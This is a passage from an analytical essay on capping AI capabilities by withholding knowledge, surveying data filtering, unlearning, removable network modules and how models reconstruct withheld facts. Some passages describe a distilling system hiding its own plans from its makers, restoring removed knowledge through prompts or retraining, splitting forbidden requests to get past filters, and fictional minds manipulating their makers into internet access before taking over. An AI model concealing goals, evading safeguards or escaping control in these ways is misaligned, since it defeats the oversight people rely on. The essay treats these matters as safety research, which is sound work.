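A system that knows only about solvents isn't much use by itself, so Drexler would combine specialists. In his example of an engineering service, one specialist discusses the requirements with the customer, another turns the discussion into a formal specification, and others propose designs and test them in simulation. A curator stores the best designs in a catalog, which lets the service learn from experience, but only about designs. Drexler warned that combining safe specialists in the same way could produce a system with practically unlimited abilities.

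### Trusting the system that does the distilling

The first step puts a lot of trust in a system that nobody understands. If the system already had plans of its own, it might hide them in the program it was supposed to shorten. Drexler assumed developers would act before this became a problem. He expected the ability to improve AI systems to appear before any system became a dangerous agent. If it didn't, he thought developers could return to an early, harmless checkpoint and develop the ability again under tighter control.

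He also argued that distillation would tend to remove plans. A specific plan for the outside world must contain facts about that world, and a general learner doesn't need those facts. Even if the plan were mixed into parts the learner does need, a capable distiller could write new, shorter parts that do the same job, without anyone having to find the plan first.

This argument holds only if the distiller tries to produce the shortest program it can. No general method can find the shortest program for a job, so a distiller could stop early, leave room for a plan, and give its makers no obvious sign of a problem. They could compare its programs with those of other distillers, but the scheme still depends heavily on Drexler's assumption that the system isn't yet working against them.

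Today's language models also don't fit the first step very well. Drexler pointed out that machine learning already separates learning ability from knowledge. An untrained network does start with almost no knowledge, but it learns very slowly. The chemistry assistant's ability to learn quickly from a pasted chapter develops during pre-training, along with its knowledge. Researchers' experiments are closer to Drexler's second step. The researchers control what goes into pre-training and see what the model fails to learn.

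### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help somebody make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed mainly in how the researchers had filtered the text.

Hundreds of millions of documents are too many to examine closely, so the filter has two stages. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, go straight into the training data. The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labeled documents. It scores the remaining documents, and the researchers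 discard those that score above a threshold.

In one test, the list flagged 98 percent of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. When the researchers discarded every document the list flagged, they removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.36 percent from a shorter final phase with more specialized text. Adding the classifier to the final phase reduced the share removed from that phase to 4.96 percent. Building the filter and running both of its stages on all the text took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

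O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public benchmark called WMDP-Bio, whose questions concern topics close to biological weapons but have fairly harmless answers. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scores each answer separately and can't compare them. Guessing would get about 25 percent on either test.

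| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Multiple choice (%) | Answers scored separately (%) | General tests, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| List only | List only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| List only | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | List only | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

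When the models couldn't compare the answers, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. They still scored above that level on the multiple-choice test, possibly because they had learned tricks for answering such questions. Filtering made little difference on the general tests, which cover academic subjects, common sense and reading. However, the harshest filter lowered the score by 1.7 points on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, including biology.

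The drop in biology looks less impressive because the unfiltered model knew so little to begin with. It beat guessing by only 11 points on the harder test, so filtering couldn't have lowered the score much more. O'Brien and colleagues could afford to train their models only to a modest level, and they say that other open models of the same size are more capable. This makes it harder to extrapolate from their results to a model that knows biology as well as a graduate student does.

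O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the unwanted topics by retraining them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about those topics. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining, more than ten times as many as the safeguards the researchers had added to models after training. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the text the models originally learned from, and the researchers agree that it isn't much in absolute terms. They think the difficulty of collecting good text on a dangerous subject may protect a filtered model more than the cost of retraining does.

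The team also had a language model rewrite the unwanted papers with errors and added these to the training data, hoping that a model that had learned the wrong facts would be harder to teach than one that had learned nothing about the topic. This made little difference, and training on the false papers often improved the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess better.

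### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues also gave real models two exams like the ones the imaginary chemistry assistants took, but on biology instead of explosives. They collected the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial language model, write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert had to be able to answer each question from memory, while other people had to find it hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The closed-book exam gave a model only the question, and the open-book exam added the abstract.

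Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well on the open-book exam. They could use information on the withheld subject once they were given it, so filtering had limited only their access to it.

The exam was deliberately easy. A model could pass by finding the right sentence in a short passage, which is only a small part of learning a subject. A model that passed might still fail to learn from a textbook in which every chapter depends on the one before. The experiment doesn't show how far a filtered model would get with a whole course in biology.

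Circuit breaking did lower the open-book scores. This technique retrains a finished model so that text on a chosen subject scrambles the network's internal calculations. Filtered models retrained this way resisted answering the questions even when given the abstract. Circuit breaking can thus restrict the use of new information in one subject, which filtering can't do. However, none of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or in combination, withstood every attack.

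The researchers see some advantage in this failure of filtering, because a company that keeps its model on its own computers could connect the model to a database on the withheld subject for trusted users only. They also point out that someone who can give a model a search engine could use the search engine directly, so the model may not add much. This argument holds for finding a passage, but not for having it explained.

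### Filtering single tokens

A document filter keeps or discards whole pages, so it can't deal well with a greenhouse farming article that has one sentence about food poisoning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Radford knew from earlier work how much a model can learn from fragments, because GPT-2, which he helped build, had learned some French from short phrases in English pages.

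Rathi and Radford chose to withhold medicine and keep biology, a neighboring subject. They trained a classifier to score how medical each token is in its context, since the word "virus" may come from a page about computer security. They then tried two methods. In the first, the model still sees the medical tokens, but the training algorithm ignores its predictions of them, so it gets no practice at producing medical text. The second method also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees the original token.

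To measure the effect, they recorded the loss on medical articles of a filtered model trained with *C* FLOP of compute. They then worked out the smaller amount, *C*′, with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The ratio *C*/*C*′ is the compute slowdown. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. For the largest, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with placeholders and about 30-fold when they filtered whole documents. A filtered model trained with 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP would therefore predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered one trained with 10¹⁷.

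Exam results were similar. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. Token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When Rathi and Radford asked the models common health questions, the token-filtered ones often produced nonsense, including the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

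The slowdown grew with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford found that the loss on medical text still fell as they added compute, but more slowly for filtered models. We can see the consequence with a simplified scaling law that leaves out the part of the loss that no model can remove. Suppose the loss is *kC*⁻ᵅ for unfiltered models and *kC*⁻ᵝ for filtered ones, where β is smaller than α. Writing *r* for β/α, the two losses are equal when

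*C*′ = *C*ʳ, so the slowdown is *C*/*C*′ = *C*¹⁻ʳ.

Since *r* is less than 1, the slowdown rises with *C*. If *r* were one half, a hundred times as much compute would make the slowdown ten times as large.

The formula doesn't explain why the filtered models improve more slowly. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in its own experiments and offers a possible reason. A small model improves at medical text mainly by learning grammar and common words, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned those, so more of its improvement comes from learning medicine itself, which a filtered model can't learn from other subjects.

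The 7,000-fold figure compares filtered models to unfiltered ones, so it doesn't establish a capability cap. A filtered model whose loss keeps falling may eventually pass any fixed level. At Aguirre's proposed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a 7,000-fold slowdown would leave a model as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about eleven times what Gundlach and colleagues gave as typical for a large model of 2023. The slowdown would probably be greater at that scale if the trend continued, but the largest model in the experiment was thousands of times too small to test this.

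Rathi and Radford mention that the trend might even reverse. A large enough model might learn a subject from the few examples that always slip through the filter, or from a handful that someone puts in the context window. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 percent of tokens, and when they added errors on purpose, even small increases made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but the model then does somewhat worse on the subjects that the designers want to keep.

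They also labeled the data with models much more capable than the ones they were training. Developers of the most advanced models won't be able to do this, because they will have no stronger model to use.

### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires designers to choose the forbidden subjects before training starts. If they change their minds, they have to train the model again or try to remove the knowledge from the finished one, which researchers call machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that people use this term for too many different things. They would reserve it for the following task. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget, and *M*(*S*) the model that results from training on data *S*. Then unlearning should satisfy

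Unlearn(*M*(*D*), *F*) ≈ *M*(*D* without *F*).

The altered model should be indistinguishable from one that was never trained on *F*. Yoon and colleagues object that many methods described as unlearning only make certain answers less likely, teach the model to refuse, or replace one answer with another. A test that only checks whether the model still gives the forbidden answer can't distinguish these methods from real removal.

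An order to forget bomb-making leaves open which data belong in *F*. Yoon and colleagues ask whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. The company with the chemistry assistant would have to answer the same question before it could filter anything. Yoon and colleagues' definition also implies that perfect unlearning could do no better than perfect filtering, so a model that had perfectly unlearned a subject would still pass an open-book exam if a filtered model could.

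### Knowledge in removable parts

Designers can also decide during training where in the network a subject will go, so that they can take it out later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside about 3 percent of the units in every layer for the unwanted subject. In their first experiment, the network learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, and the aim was to remove Spanish. Their method treats the training text in three ways:

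- Text with a Spanish label runs through the whole network, but the training algorithm adjusts only the removable part.
- Text with an English label runs with the removable part switched off, so that the rest of the network learns to do without it.
- Text with no label trains the whole network in the usual way.

At the end, the researchers set the removable weights to zero.

The method is meant for cases where nobody can label everything correctly. In one run, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the part of the network meant for Spanish, the model did about as well on Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. Early in training, the labeled stories concentrate Spanish processing in the removable part, so unlabeled Spanish stories then mostly adjust that part too.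 Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia, then removed the part meant to hold its knowledge of biology. They compared it with one model that had seen no biology articles and another that had also seen none on medicine, chemistry or the environment. At equal performance on other subjects, the model with the part removed was worse at biology than either. The method took about 5 or 6 percent more training compute.

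They also measured how much biology text each model needed before it caught up with an ordinary model:

| How the model lost its biology | Tokens of biology needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU, a method of unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles only | 85 million |
| Filter for biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Removable part | 92 million |

The removable part held out as well as the stricter filter, and much better than unlearning. Shilov and colleagues expect it to have the same weakness as filtering when somebody supplies the missing information in the context window, but they didn't test this.

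Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. They gave each layer of an 800-million-weight network four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The network also had a larger core that was always active. Text on one of the four subjects always adjusted that subject's module, but adjusted the core only half of the time. While the core was learning from general text, a randomly chosen module was sometimes active too, so that the core learned to work with or without modules.

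The owner can then switch each module on or off. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so one training run could produce a version for virologists, another for security engineers, and a third for the public with none of the four subjects. Roland and colleagues compared five such versions with five models they had trained separately on filtered text. The two sets performed about equally well, and the single run took a fifth of the compute. In further tests on networks of up to 5 billion weights, the modules still matched filtering closely, apart from one odd result at the largest size. The loss of ability in the withheld subjects grew with the size of the network.

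A simpler method did nearly as well in most of these tests. The researchers trained a network on general text, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each subject. The modules were better when several subjects were active at once, and when the researchers labeled only half the training text. In the half-labeled test, the network with its modules switched off predicted the withheld subjects as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through its training. The filtered model and the one with add-ons matched an ordinary model 85 percent of the way through.

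Even 60 percent seems a weak limit next to a 7,000-fold slowdown. One reason is that the ordinary model hadn't learned much about these subjects. Each subject made up only about a quarter of a percent of its training text, so most of its skill at predicting a virology paper came from general knowledge of English and scientific writing, which withholding virology can't remove.

Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also don't know what happens when developers later train such a network to follow instructions, which might blur the boundaries between the modules. Like Shilov and colleagues, they judged their networks by loss and didn't test whether anyone could do something dangerous with them.

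### Knowledge and attitudes

All these experiments used stand-ins for the knowledge that designers fear, partly for safety and partly because small models can't do anything dangerous even without a filter. They also all withheld knowledge of a subject, whereas attempts to filter out bad behavior have gone less well. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams who removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data and then trained their models to be safe. The resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suspected that a model has to learn what toxic text is like to avoid it.

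O'Brien and colleagues think this explanation holds for attitudes but not for facts. A model can be rude, or try to help with a harmful request, without any precise information. But details of a virus appear in only a small fraction of documents, and a model that never sees those documents has nowhere else to get them. If this is correct, designers can use filtering for what Bostrom called capability control but shouldn't expect it to do much for motivation selection.

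Rathi and Radford tested whether a model without medical knowledge is harder to control. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens learned this better than an unfiltered model and refused about twice as many medical questions in a later test. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

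They suggest that the first model had an easy task because it only had to detect that the words were unfamiliar. Consistent with this, their filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects about as well as an unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Toxic text lacks this clue, because an insult usually consists of words that also appear in many harmless sentences. Those words will be familiar to a model even if the designers have removed every insult from its training data.

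## What a learner can work out from what it is given

A model can know nothing about a subject withheld from it and still pass an open-book exam on that subject, so a filter can limit a model's information without limiting its intelligence. To make this distinction precise, we need a measure of intelligence that doesn't count what a system already knows.

### Skill gained per unit of experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed such a measure. He objected to judging AI systems by their skill at a task, such as chess, because developers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns information into new skill. Leaving out some weights and averages, a system's score on one task is

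(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while it learns. Chollet measures both as fractions of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Generalization difficulty is roughly the share of that program that the system has to work out for itself because neither its priors nor its experience contain it. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its average score over a range of tasks.

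Suppose the shortest program for passing an exam on explosives is 1,000 bits long. An unfiltered chemistry assistant starts with 600 of those bits and gets 200 more from a textbook. A filtered one starts with 100 and gets 700 from the textbook. Each has to work out the last 200 bits for itself and scores 90 percent on the exam. Chollet's formula gives the unfiltered assistant an intelligence of 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.225 and the filtered one 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.225. The filter removed 500 bits of knowledge but left the assistant's intelligence at this task unchanged. The filter would hardly affect any term in the formula for an exam on solvents that doesn't involve those 500 bits, because Chollet counts only relevant information.

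He also defines a system's potential at a task as the highest skill it could reach after the best possible lessons. In the notation used earlier, this is the largest value of P(*E*, *T*₀) for any experience *E*. A capability cap limits this potential, while an access limit only makes some lessons hard to get, without changing the potential. Potential also differs from intelligence in Chollet's sense, since a slow learner may reach the same skill as a fast one if it is taught for long enough.

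Nobody can calculate exact scores for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that, in practice, the scores may measure only aptitude for the abstract puzzles in ARC, Chollet's own benchmark. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills. Neither objection matters much for capping, because the designer is worried about the system acquiring a skill.

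### Giving back what was removed

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, used a similar distinction to argue that removing knowledge from a model can't by itself stop people from using the model for a forbidden purpose. They count as knowledge any information available to the model, whether in its weights, in the prompt, or in a database it can search. They also separate two reasons for unlearning, and their argument concerns only the second. The first is that a person wants a company to delete her data, in which case it is enough for the model to behave as if it had never been trained on that data. The second is that a developer wants a model to be unable to help with something such as weapons, which requires much more because it doesn't matter which data taught the model to do it.

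In one example, a model knows six basic features: ears, eyes, tail, big, striped, and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose tigers are a forbidden subject and the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped" because it needs them for other animals, so a user can write that a "glorp" is a big, striped cat and then ask about glorps. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "striped", and the model could then no longer reason about zebras.

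Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. Let *M* be the original model, *M*′ the model after the removal, and *x* a question about the removed subject. Then, with a suitable prompt,

*M*′(prompt + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*).

Better removal methods won't help, because a user can explain tigers even to a model that was never trained on the forbidden data. A user can likewise describe a bomb to a model that doesn't recognize the word but has learned enough chemistry to use the description.

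They conclude that developers also have to filter what users ask and what the model answers. They don't expect such filters to be reliable either, because whether a request is harmful depends on its context, and a user can split a forbidden question into parts that each look harmless. Even a refusal may help a user work out which recipes are worth looking for.

The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't consider how long the prompt would have to be. One line is enough to restore tigers because everything else about them is still in the model. If the developer had removed the features too, the user would have to supply those as well, and for a real subject that might take a shelf of books. The user must also have the missing material. So the protection that removal gives depends on how much of the subject the model can't work out from what remains.

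### Theorems and coin flips

Suppose that designers delete every text which states that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A system that knows school algebra can recover this fact, because

*n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1,

and 2*n* − 1 is the *n*th odd number. Adding it therefore always takes the total from (*n* − 1)² to *n*². The deleted texts contained nothing that didn't already follow from what the system knew.

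Now suppose that a technician fills 20 bottles and flips a coin for each one to decide between acid and alkali. The designers delete the technician's list of what each bottle contains. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible lists, and nothing in the system's data makes any of them more likely than the others. The system therefore has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of guessing all 20 correctly. A superintelligence would do no better than random guessing, since it would have no information about how the coins fell.

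The first fact is derivable and the second is contingent. The second guarantee is as strong as any that a designer could hope for, but it depends on several conditions:

- The facts must be independent of one another and of everything the system knows. If the technician had alternated acid and alkali, the system would have only two likely lists to choose from.
- The task must require nearly all of them. A random guesser gets at least 15 of the 20 bottles right about 2 percent of the time.
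- The system must not be able to check its guesses. If somebody tells it after each guess whether that bottle was right, it will know the whole list after 20 guesses. If it learns only whether a complete list is right, it will need about half a million attempts on average.

Most subjects contain both kinds of knowledge. Physics uses a lot of mathematics, but Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that a theory can be mathematically consistent and describe a universe other than ours. Physicists already have several candidates for a theory of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, and no experiment has shown which, if any, is correct. An AI could propose a better candidate, but people would still have to test it.

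Current models can derive a lot from known principles. A Russian news report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), describes a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The physicists first marked several of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. Cutting off internet access made little difference to the accuracy of the models they tested, so that restriction would have done little to limit what the models could solve. However, the problems required only known methods, and the physicists couldn't rule out that the models had seen something similar in training.

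There are also facts about the future that no amount of intelligence could derive. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Heninger and Johnson, discusses chaotic systems, in which any small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. After about 10 days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past years. If the error doubles every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 days to the forecast. One reader replied that people cope with weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where its movements are easy to control. An agent that can act may not need the prediction, so unpredictability limits what it can forecast more than what it can achieve.

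### Piecing together scattered hints

A filter can delete every statement of a fact and still leave hints from which the fact follows. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can combine such hints. In one experiment, they retrained GPT-3.5 on documents that gave distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". These hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, which no document named. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the hidden place it helped to locate.

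The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without the documents in the prompt or any chain of thought. On average, it named the right city 56 percent of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked about typical food in the hidden city, with dishes from neighboring countries as the wrong options, it gave the right answer a 57 percent probability.

In other experiments, models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write the definition of the function that linked them, and models trained on single coin flips could judge how biased a coin was. The coin task shows that models can use evidence spread thinly across many examples. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 percent or 80 percent of the time. The researchers compared the probabilities that the retrained models gave to the two answers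 and could identify the right coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

The model could have derived the hidden city's location from its distances to other cities, because it already knew where those cities were. One exact distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third determines which point is correct. A navigator with a globe could therefore find Paris from three distances. The model had about 5,000 examples for each place, though they contained some deliberate error. In Chollet's terms, this is very inefficient learning. The models also did badly at harder tasks, such as recognizing that their data came from a mixture of two functions.

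Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to reconstruct anything dangerous in this way. Their data sets contained little besides the hints, while the hints in real training text are buried among irrelevant documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and today's models are far stronger than either. Their judgment therefore gives little reason for confidence now, although they couldn't be sure that size explained the difference between the two models.

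Models may also use hints about how reliable a source is. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models learned more from sources that had proved reliable during training than from unreliable ones. If models do this with ordinary text, a designer who plants false papers in the training data can't count on the model to treat them as true.

### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers have withheld everything written after a certain date, which gives them many real discoveries to test for. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that telling a modern model to pretend the year is 1914 produced unconvincing results, and that up to a fifth of the outputs included disclaimers about what people didn't yet know. Retraining on old texts helped, but human readers could still tell the model's writing from real writing of the period. Only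 training from scratch on period text can guarantee that later ideas stay out.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. Asked about a second world war, the model predicted that one was unlikely because the nations had had enough of fighting, though it listed possible flashpoints, including China and Japan. The newspapers of 1930 reported the tensions, but it was not yet certain that they would lead to war.

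The developers also measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared several such models by the average number of bits they need to encode each byte of text, where fewer bits mean better predictions. The models needed 19 to 42 percent more bits for text from after their cutoffs. Llama 3.1, a modern model with a 2023 cutoff, also needed 42 percent more, so it can't make up for the missing data by inference either.

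These cutoffs are imprecise, and a document's date doesn't show how much of that year's knowledge a model has. Despite a filter for later material, talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War, partly because old books are reissued with new prefaces. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840, found that the model's surprise rose gradually, starting before the cutoff, rather than jumping at it. The court chronicles that make up most of its text for the period end in 1820, because officials compiled the next set only in 1856.

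The most direct test of discovery is Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. Berecki's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, a 2026 Croatian news item, reports that the model failed to discover relativity and quantum physics.

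The missing data does not explain this failure. Maxwell's equations and the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no sign that the Earth's motion affects the speed of light, were in print before 1900, and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. A good enough physicist could have worked out most of the theory from what was published before the cutoff. The experiment therefore shows that a small model lacks the ability, but it provides little evidence about what a much larger model would do with the same texts. If a larger model did succeed, its makers would first have to show that nothing about Einstein had leaked into its training data.

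### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message*, a story by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), is about how much a mind far better than Einstein's could work out from much less evidence. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. They stop after a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits. People notice that the bits form a grid, and after years of work their best theory is that it is a picture of objects in five dimensions. A second grid arrives ten years later, and from it they work out how the objects move. Eventually they realize that their world is a simulation and that its makers, who think far more slowly than they do, are trying to teach them the word for "rock".

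Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence using a webcam to watch an apple fall would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favorite. He accepts that one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that a bit completely uncorrelated with something gives no information about it. But he warns against assuming that a limit must be low just because it exists.

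A physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He grants that a few frames would reveal that there are objects, that they move in three dimensions, and that the apple falls with constant acceleration, but he denies that the frames could reveal why it falls.

According to Newton, all masses attract each other, including apples. Take two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a meter apart. The force between them is

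*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = (6.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

The gravitational pull between the apples would move each one little more than a billionth of a meter in ten seconds. The reply's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times as hard as the other apple does. A webcam would show two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. To keep that theory, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture was out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

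More frames of a falling apple wouldn't help much, since the 2,001st adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, an extremely sensitive balance, and a cage to keep out the wind. The evidence that separates Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder to get. As Science 2.0 explains, it included a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers observed during an eclipse in 1919.

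The reply opens with pictures of an apple and some grass, which titotal later reveals are computer graphics made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. This answers the possible objection that real apples need atoms, and atoms need the right laws of physics, so any apple is indirect evidence for those laws.

The two writers disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky says only that the right theory would be on the list of hypotheses, and titotal argues that it wouldn't be near the top. In the case of the 20 bottles, anyone can write out all 1,048,576 possible lists, including the right one, but that doesn't help them choose a bottle. A capability needs enough evidence to pick out the right hypothesis. titotal's reply is convincing on that point, and it supports withholding contingent facts by design. *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message*, a later repost, also summarizes the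 story more modestly, referring to principles "on the order of Galilean gravity", meaning the constant acceleration that titotal grants.

Yudkowsky is also right that people are bad at judging how much a body of data reveals, and this matters to the designer. A list of hypotheses becomes far more useful once a system can run experiments, since it can use the list to choose what to test. In the story, the simulated people take over only after they have persuaded their makers to give them internet access and have read the makers' physics papers. As titotal points out, a useful AI system is also unlikely to be limited to three frames. A language model is trained on billions of documents written by people who knew the withheld facts, so those documents may well contain the correlations that the frames of the apple lack.

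Einstein's case gives some support to both sides. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind that the data gave Einstein almost no reason to abandon Newton. Astronomers had explained Mercury's orbit by an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, and Zahavy thinks an AI trained to reduce its errors would have done the same. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but not that it could come up with those assumptions. Einstein came up with them years before the eclipse, so a shortage of data isn't always enough to stop a strong reasoner, although he had two centuries of physics to start from.

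### When missing data makes a worse learner

So far, we have treated the learner's intelligence as fixed while its information varies, but this is only partly true for a language model. Chollet distinguishes the system that learns, such as the algorithm that trains a neural network, from the program it produces, such as the trained network. Filtering the training data leaves the algorithm unchanged. But a trained language model also learns from the text in its context window, and it acquired that ability from its training data. If designers withhold enough of that data, they should expect the model to learn less well and to know less.

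An online essay, *Limits to Learning*, argues that data sets a fundamental limit to intelligence of any kind. The scaling law from earlier gives a simple version of the argument. With *D* tokens of text, the loss of a network can't fall below

*E* + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

however many weights it has. If β is one third, cutting the text to a thousandth makes the second term ten times as large. Part of this extra loss is only missing facts, so the formula doesn't tell us how much learning ability goes with them.

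The essay also points out that hardly anyone invents counting or positional numerals alone. The Romans never replaced their clumsy system, though they were presumably no less intelligent than we are. The essay then offers a choice between an IQ of 200 and all the research papers of the next fifty years. It goes too far in concluding that an individual human is hardly more intelligent than a chimpanzee, because by its own account humans have an inborn drive to imitate that chimpanzees lack, and that is a difference in the learner.

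Talkie provides some evidence from machines. Its developers found that, for the same training compute, a model trained on ordinary automatic transcriptions of old books reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple clean-up of the errors raised this to 70 percent. The books were the same, so the lower-quality text weakened the model, though nobody had set out to withhold a subject.

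Withholding human data has much less effect on a learner that can produce its own. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, took days to surpass what people had learned about the game over centuries. It could learn by playing against itself because the rules were enough to determine who had won. *Limits to Learning* treats Go as an exception, since learning about the real world requires observation. Mathematics is closer to Go, because a computer can check a formal proof without observing anything. A designer therefore can't rely on withholding texts to stop a strong system from learning a branch of mathematics, but doing so might stop it from learning the measured properties of a virus.

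The more tasks depend on a fact, the more a system loses when that fact is withheld. Few other tasks need the exact recipe for a particular explosive, so the company can remove it from the chemistry assistant's training data with almost no effect on its other work. But a strong reasoner might work out much of the recipe from the rest of chemistry, as the model did with the hidden city. To prevent this, the company would have to remove reaction energies, oxidizers and much else of general chemistry, which would also make it harder for the assistant to learn about solvents.

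## Stopping the learning

The company could let the assistant keep everything it knows and prevent it from learning any more, instead of removing general chemistry from its training data. If only systems that don't learn can have caps, this would seem to be the way to cap the assistant. The obvious first step is to freeze the weights, as most developers already do for a model in use. But a frozen model still learns from the text in its context window, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did in the open-book exam.

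### How a frozen network learns from its prompt

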